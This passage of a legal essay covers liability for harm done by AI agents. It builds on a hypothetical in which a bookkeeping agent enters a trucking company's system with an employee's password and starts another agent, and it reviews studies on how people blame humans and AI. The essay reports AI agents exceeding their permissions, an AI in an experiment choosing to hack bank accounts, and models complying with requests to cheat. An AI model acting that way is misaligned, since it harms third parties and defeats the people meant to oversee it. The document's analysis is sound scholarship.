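For the last of these, Mukherjee and Chang use a formula from a 1947 decision by the American judge Learned Hand. A precaution is due if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose that one bookkeeping job in 10,000 leads to a break-in that costs an outsider $200,000, so the expected loss is $20 a job. If asking the bookkeeper to approve every new login would prevent the break-in and take $1 of her time per job, the service was careless not to ask.

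The second part of the proposal is a causal graph with one point for each person, company and AI agent, and arrows showing who influenced whom. Each arrow has a label for the type of influence, such as a prompt or a design choice, and a weight for its legal significance. In the copyright example, the arrow from the developer to CreatorBot is heavy. The arrow from the user is light if the user only asked for a report, but heavy if the user told the agent to get past a competitor's access restrictions. The arrow from CreatorBot to the ScraperBots does not break the chain of causation, because launching them is the risk that the developer's design created.

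The graph does lead back to humans, since an AI agent can appear in the middle of it but can never be where liability ends. The proposal also passes Kelsen's test easily because its rule needs no fiction. A developer is liable if its design documents, test results and safeguards show that it was at fault. A claimant can already ask for all of that evidence in an ordinary negligence case, so the proposal mainly adds a way to organise it, which might help a jury facing three defendants and two agents.

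Mukherjee and Chang would treat a developer as knowing about risks that appear in its model's training data, though they accept that courts would have to work out the limits. This use of training data as evidence of foresight is the most troublesome part of their proposal, because a model trained on much of the internet has processed descriptions of almost every kind of harm. Without a strict limit, nearly all harm would count as foreseeable, and negligence would in effect become liability without fault.

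A warning that an agent logs at 2 a.m. is good evidence that the risk was detectable, but it doesn't show that any person could have acted in time unless somebody had a duty to watch. Firms also have a reason to keep fewer logs, because logs can be used as evidence against them. Courts could weaken that incentive by treating missing logs as a sign of carelessness.

The worked example also has no deployer, although the framework allows for one. Its graph contains only a developer, a user and the two kinds of agent, so it does not divide the weight between the firm that trained a model and the firm that configured it. That division is likely to be the most expensive argument in the trucking case.

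### Identifiers and records of authority

The trucking company cannot sue anyone until it finds out whose agent logged in, and its records show only an employee's password. Several proposals would make agents easier to trace.

The simplest is the label that Perplexity declined to use, which identifies the kind of software visiting a website. Constantin reports that Amazon also complains that Muse does not identify itself while browsing. Labels are easy to add, but software can omit or fake them. They also make it easy to exclude a competitor, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that Amazon has its own shopping agent. A firm that fears exclusion has a commercial reason not to label its agent, even if the agent does nothing wrong.

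A more ambitious idea is to attach proof of authority to each request. In 2025 the computer scientist Tobin South and colleagues proposed extending websites' existing login standards so that an agent would carry one credential for its user, one for itself and one recording the powers the user had delegated to it. A website could then reject a request that went beyond those powers. Riedl and Desai give a legal reason for such a system. A human agent's duty to disclose the principal lets outsiders decide whether to do business with the principal, and current software agents have no equivalent.

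Patel is more interested in what a firm can prove afterwards. A good transaction log would separate the user's instructions from the system's inferences, and the merchant's terms from those the agent accepted. In the trucking case, the instruction was to finish the accounts, while looking in somebody else's system was the agent's inference. A log that merged the two would make the bookkeeper look much worse. The Future of Privacy Forum observes that logs can help a provider show that the user authorised the agent, which is also a good reason to give the user a copy.

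Blycha and colleagues argue that current technical standards can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a legal register that would link every agent to one or more identified legal persons. Software would check each act against machine-readable legal conditions before it happened, and the responsible person could revoke the agent's authority. The limits they list include participants who stay outside the system, and they have not yet tested the design in practice. A register that names three firms for one agent would also not settle the dispute among those firms over who is responsible.

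| Proposal | What it records | What it would have done for the trucking company |
|---|---|---|
| Label | That the visitor is an AI agent | Little, since the agent appeared as an employee |
| Proof of delegated authority | The powers that the user gave the agent | Stopped the login, if the system required such proof from everyone |
| Transaction log | Which steps the user ordered and which the agent inferred | Shown how the break-in happened, once a court ordered the service to produce the log |
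| Legal register | The person or firm responsible for the agent | Named a defendant, if someone could connect the login to the agent |

These measures work best on agents that identify themselves as agents. When an agent logs in with a valid employee password, the website has no reason to require anything else. In that case the bookkeeping service has the most useful control, because it can restrict where its agents go and record every system they enter.

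### Who pays the $200,000?

The furniture shop has the best defence. Its bookkeeper asked for finished accounts, supplied no password and could not see the second agent. If the agent had ordered timber for the shop, the order would probably have bound the shop, which would have had the strongest link to it under article 7 of the Model Law. But someone who uses a machine with reasonable care does not usually have to pay when it malfunctions and harms a stranger. The trucking company would therefore need evidence of carelessness, such as an alert that the bookkeeper dismissed or an instruction to get the invoices by any means.

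This result is odd if one compares the agent with an employee. If a junior clerk had carelessly damaged the schedule while collecting the invoices, the shop might have had to pay as the clerk's employer, even if the shop itself had done nothing wrong. Ayres and Balkin's principle that nobody should get a lower duty of care by using software instead of a person would narrow the difference.

The bookkeeping service would argue that the model departed from its training, that the developer gave no warning and that the shop accepted responsibility in the terms of service. The last argument does not work against the trucking company, which never agreed to those terms. The other two are stronger, but the service let its agents reach outside systems and start more agents without asking anyone. It was also the firm best placed to notice an unfamiliar login as it happened.

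The developer would say that it sells a general-purpose model to thousands of businesses, that it told them to restrict access, and that it did not know what this service was doing. Its own test results could undermine that defence if the model had used passwords without permission in testing, because the developer would then have known about this kind of harm before it sold the model.

California is making a similar argument in its lawsuit against OpenAI, which Blycha and colleagues describe as a test of how adequate an AI company's safeguards must be. The state alleges more than 80 losses of control, but without the number of tests, this count does not show how often agents behave this way.

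Publishing such results can help a developer, because a deployer who has read them can no longer claim not to have known. A developer that finds the same problem and doesn't disclose it has a much weaker case against its customer. In California, no user, deployer or developer could argue that the agent caused the harm autonomously, because Assembly Bill 316 bans that defence.

The defendants would ask how an agent found a working password. If an employee of the trucking company had left it in a shared document, a jury might blame the company for part of the loss. American courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the company would stress the damage to its data. Courts disagree, however, about whether data counts as property for this purpose.

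Suppose the claim survives and a jury puts 50% of the fault on the service, 30% on the developer and 20% on the trucking company. The service owes $100,000, the developer $60,000, and the trucking company bears the remaining $40,000. If the service is bankrupt, the trucking company collects only the developer's $60,000 in states where each defendant pays just its own share. In states where a claimant can collect the whole award from any defendant, the developer may have to pay $160,000.

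The contract between the two firms may change the result again. If the service had promised to cover the developer's legal losses, a solvent service would end up paying the full $160,000, and the developer would lose nothing by selling a model that misbehaves.

A legislature could simplify this by making the deployer pay first, whether or not it was careless, and letting it recover a share from the developer. The trucking company would have one defendant instead of three and would not need to prove what anyone had foreseen. Blycha and colleagues warn that firms may stop using agents if they face strict liability without a practical way to manage or insure the risk. A small bookkeeping service might also have far less than $200,000. The rule would therefore need compulsory insurance, and it should stop developers from using their contracts to leave the deployer with the whole loss.

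## Whom people blame when software is named as the actor

The split of fault in the trucking case was only an example. Real jurors get little guidance on such percentages, and lawyers settle most claims by guessing what a jury would do. Suppose a car's software and its human supervisor both fail to notice a pedestrian, who is hit and suffers $500,000 in losses in a state where each defendant pays only its own share. If the carmaker expects a jury to assign it 20% of the fault, it has little reason to offer more than $100,000, but if it expects 60%, an offer of $300,000 makes sense. Avery (2022), in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, points out that jurors' beliefs affect settlements in this way even in cases that never reach a jury.

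Experiments show that people sometimes blame the machine, which cannot pay damages, and sometimes the nearest human, who may have had little control over the machine.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish named the moral crumple zone after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the technology and the firms behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. As Avery recounts, a faulty device made the autopilot disconnect, the pilots then made a series of fatal errors, and all 228 people on board died. The public and the official report mainly blamed the pilots and treated the mechanical fault almost as an afterthought.

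In the best-known case involving a self-driving car, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if needed. In video of the crash, the driver is looking down, then looks up and gasps.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes for the federal government, found that the driver had been looking at a phone. It also found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. The board criticised Uber for poor safety procedures and doing too little to keep its drivers attentive.

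Uber settled with Herzberg's family within weeks, and in 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

The outcome fits Elish's pattern, because Uber designed the test and only the driver got a criminal record. But the driver's one job was to watch the road, so it was reasonable to partly blame the driver. The case ended in a plea, so we also can't tell from it how jurors would have divided the blame.

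Avery tested this on Americans eligible for jury service. Thirty of them read about 16 crashes in which a partly automated car had told its driver to take over. They rated fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI), and the average was 12.5. Avery then asked other groups to choose between the driver and the AI's developers, or between the driver and the company that created the AI. The averages were 12.5 and 15.4, so people still mostly blamed the driver when they could blame the AI's makers instead.

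These scores alone do not prove a bias against humans, since people might blame whoever was driving last. Avery's other main experiment addresses this by comparing a machine with a human in the same role. In the story, a judge follows a recommendation to set bail at $40,000, when $5,000 would have been more usual, and researchers later suspect racial bias. The 130 participants used a scale on which 0 meant the judge was definitely at fault. Their average was 37.6 when an AI had made the recommendation and 46.8, close to an even split, when a human expert had.

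Participants also thought the AI had much less moral capacity than the judge. Avery's explanation is that people look for someone capable of doing wrong, and a machine doesn't qualify. The nine-point difference is much smaller than the car results might suggest, but it could still matter in negotiating a large claim.

The bias may be fairly easy to correct. In a follow-up with 80 people, Avery told half of them about research showing that people perform badly when a machine hands over control. That half averaged 49.4, compared with 38.3 for the others. A lawyer defending a safety driver could call an expert witness to explain the same research.

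### When the human and the machine both fail

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked people about cars with a main driver and a backup driver, either of which could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup swerved into a pedestrian. People blamed whichever driver made the mistake. Among 786 participants, making the mistake raised a driver's blame score by 63 points out of 100, while being human rather than a machine made no significant difference.

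The result changed when the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in. A machine that drove alone and hit the pedestrian received a blame score of 76. When a human supervisor was present and failed to step in, the machine's score fell to 60, and the supervisor's was about 70. The machine's score averages the ratings for the car and its manufacturer, so adding a supervisor lowered their average blame.

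Awad and colleagues see the same pattern in the reaction to the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in 2016. Neither the driver nor the software had detected a truck crossing the road, but the press focused on an unfounded rumour that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film.

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), 302 people imagined being on a two-member team at a bank that made a harmful mistake over loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The story didn't indicate which member was to blame. On average, people with an AI teammate rated their own responsibility at 47.8 out of 100, compared with 40.8 for those with a human teammate, a small difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

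A second study asked 602 people to judge an employee instead of themselves and found a larger effect. For a serious mistake, the employee scored 65.6 when working with an AI and 51.4 when working with a human, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. The change of viewpoint probably does not explain the increase, because a later study compared the two directly and found similar gaps of about 9 points when people judged others and 10 when they judged themselves. Participants seem to have regarded the AI as bound by its instructions and the employee as free to object.

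Nyilasy and colleagues did not publish their analysis plan in advance, which leaves more room for chance findings, but all four of their studies found effects in the same direction. The result should worry anyone whose job is to approve an AI system's recommendations. A loan officer, for example, may accept blame for a system that her managers chose and that she had no time to check.

### When the AI chooses the illegal method

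*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports the experiments closest to the trucking case. In the basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money, and the system hacks into bank accounts, which the user never suggested. Participants scored each party separately from 0 to 100, so they could blame one without excusing the other.

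In an experiment by Carro and Lagnado, about 160 people rated how much they blamed an AI and its user after the AI hacked accounts. When the AI had chosen the hacking itself, it scored 74 for blame and the user 50. When the user had ordered the hacking, the AI scored 47 and the user 87. The scores hardly changed when the AI had also set itself the goal of gaining power, so blame depended on who had chosen the hacking.

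Even an AI that chooses the crime gets less blame than a person would. Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles in their story, so that an AI asked a human to make money and the human decided to hack the accounts. The human scored 94 for blame and the AI scored 25. In the original story, the user scored 50 for making the same harmless request.

They also tried adding a developer who had skipped security tests. Participants thought the developer had contributed about as much to the harm as the AI. The user's ratings were lower than in the version without a developer, while the AI's hardly changed. For the trucking company, this suggests that evidence of missing tests could make jurors blame the AI company more and the bookkeeper less. This finding might not help against a developer that had tested properly, because the developer in the story had an obvious fault.

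The experiments used different questions and scales, so only the scores within a row are comparable:

| What happened in the story | Who got more blame | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| The AI had a harmless goal and chose an illegal method (Carro and Lagnado) | The AI | AI 74, user 50 |
| The user ordered the illegal method (Carro and Lagnado) | The user | User 87, AI 47 |
| A machine drove and a human supervised, and both missed the pedestrian (Awad and colleagues) | The human | Human about 70, machine 60 |
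| The car told the driver to take over before the crash (Avery) | The human | 12.5, where 50 means equal fault |
| A loan team made a mistake and nobody knew which member was to blame (Nyilasy and colleagues) | The employee, more than in an all-human team | 65.6 with an AI teammate, 51.4 with a human one |

People tend to blame the software when they are clearly told that it chose the harmful act by itself. They tend to blame the human when that person gave the order or was supposed to be supervising, or when nobody can tell who made the mistake. Real lawsuits often begin before anyone can tell who made the mistake, with each side arguing about what the logs mean. A firm's lawyers therefore have a reason to emphasise that a human was supervising, even if the supervision was a formality.

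### Less outrage, and less liability

People may also be less angry when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022) told participants that a company hired almost no women because either an algorithm or a human recruiter had given them low ratings. Outrage averaged 61 out of 100 for the algorithm and 73 for the recruiter, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. Participants thought prejudice was less likely to have motivated the algorithm.

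The difference was not significant in the first 240 participants, so Bigman and colleagues recruited more, for a total of 804. Adding participants after a non-significant result can produce false positives, but they publicly announced the extension before running it, and five further studies found the same pattern.

In another experiment, they asked 240 men whether the company was liable for intentional discrimination. Liability scored 49 if the algorithm had rated the women and 67 if the recruiter had. The lower score for the algorithm is understandable, because the participants had read that such a claim requires discriminatory intent, and it is reasonable to doubt that an algorithm has any. American law also prohibits some hiring practices that disadvantage women even when no one intends it, and the experiment did not test whether jurors would be equally lenient in those cases.

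The anger returned when people learned something damaging about the programmers. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 5.8 if the algorithm came from a company known for treating women badly, the same as for a human recruiter, and 5.0 if the company was known for treating women well. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports that a discriminatory explanation for a decision increased blame for the AI system's developer and user but not for the system itself. A plaintiff's lawyer would therefore benefit from showing the jury who built the software and what they knew.

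Technical knowledge does not seem to remove the effect. Bigman and colleagues studied employees of Norwegian technology firms and found that the gap between outrage at the algorithm and outrage at the human was larger among those who said they knew more about AI.

### Calling the software a tool or an agent

In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a portrait for $432,500 and told the public that an artificial intelligence had created it. A group of French artists had produced the image with software, building on code that a teenager had put online, and they kept all the money. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) used the sale as the model for an experiment on wording.

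About 320 people read stories about a similar artwork. The stories described the AI either as a tool that a human artist used or as an artist acting by itself. In some, the work sold at a prestigious auction, and in others it broke copyright law and led to a fine.

Calling the AI an artist made people assign more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. The shifts were modest, at roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations if the two groups were of equal size. Participants also assigned less of the fine or prize money to the artist and more to the technologist. In both versions, they considered the artist the most responsible person.

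This is good evidence against the fear that treating software as an actor excuses everyone behind it. Responsibility shifted from the person who used the AI to the person who built it. But the experiment changed what the software did in the story as well as what the story called it, so the wording may not explain the whole shift.

Bigman and colleagues also varied the wording, describing a discriminatory hiring algorithm either as a mathematical tool or as something like a human with its own tastes. People saw more prejudice in the algorithm because of the human description, but their outrage averaged 52 either way.

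The number of programs in the story may also affect blame. Carro and Lagnado retold their hacking story with the AI split into two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame score was 28, compared with 50 in the version with a single AI system. The two scores come from separate experiments, so differences between the participants could explain some of the gap. If the effect is real, a firm could benefit from describing its product as a chain of agents. The furniture shop's bookkeeper might benefit too, because a second agent did the damage.

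### Setting a goal without giving an order

These experiments all measure what people think after the harm. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied what people do beforehand, when they can leave the dishonest part of a task to a machine.

They used a simple test of honesty. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported, so reporting a six every time paid best. One group of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves, and the others had a program do it:

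| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| By writing explicit rules for the program | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the program | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, which makes the last figure look more dramatic. But the pattern also held when Köbis and colleagues measured how much people overreported, and again in a study of 801 people who could choose whether to use the program.

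This is probably because a person who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" must know that this is a lie, while a person who turns a dial towards profit never has to state the lie. A manager who tells a billing agent to "maximise collections" is in a similar position. Robodebt's averaging formula was an explicit rule, which investigators could trace to the people who approved it. A vague goal leaves much weaker evidence of what the person who set it wanted, so legal responsibility should depend on what the manager ought to have expected the software to do.

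Vagueness seems to be more of a problem than AI itself. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, they were not clearly more likely to ask a machine to cheat at dice than to ask a human. In a similar test involving taxes, people told machines to declare slightly less of their income than they told humans to declare (82.9% versus 85.0%).

When told to cheat completely, human agents obeyed about 25% to 40% of the time, although refusing cost them money, while the AI models obeyed about 60% of the time in the tax test and 95% in the dice test. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now well out of date, so the rates may be quite different for current ones. Inside a firm, however, an employee's refusal is often what stops a bad instruction, so a firm that replaces the employee with AI needs another check.

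Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that it made players more cooperative in a game about avoiding a shared loss. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found that secretly handing decisions to a language model did not reduce what players earned. Unlike the dice test, neither game let people profit from a lie without having to state it.

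### Would a deeming clause change a verdict?

None of these experiments tested a deeming clause. Epstein and colleagues came closest, but their participants read a story about an artwork. A judge would tell jurors about the clause and might instruct them to use it for only one purpose. Jurors might give the clause more weight than a storyteller's choice of words, or ignore it and blame whoever seemed careless.

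It is hard to guess which way the effect would go. If jurors learned that under Alabama law the software was operating the sleeping teacher's car, they might blame the teacher less and the maker more, like the participants who read about the AI artist. Or they might be no angrier than before, like the people who read about the humanlike hiring algorithm. In some negligence trials, jurors would never hear of the clause, because it applies only to traffic offences.

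Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by showing mock juries the same crash and changing only the law, so that one group hears of no special rule, another hears that the software was the operator, and a third hears that the manufacturer was. The juries should deliberate before dividing the fault and setting damages. Participants in the earlier experiments answered alone and online, after reading a short story with no lawyers or witnesses. Avery warns that discussion can push groups towards more extreme positions, in which case the bias against human operators could be stronger in a real jury room.

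The verdict form would also matter. Carro and Lagnado let participants give the AI 74 points of blame, but a court that divides damages needs defendants who can pay. If the form lists only the user, the deployer and the developer, jurors who mainly blame the AI will have to assign its share to one of them. They might choose the developer for building the system or the user for trusting it. That choice could affect the trucking company's $200,000 more than the statute's term for the software does.
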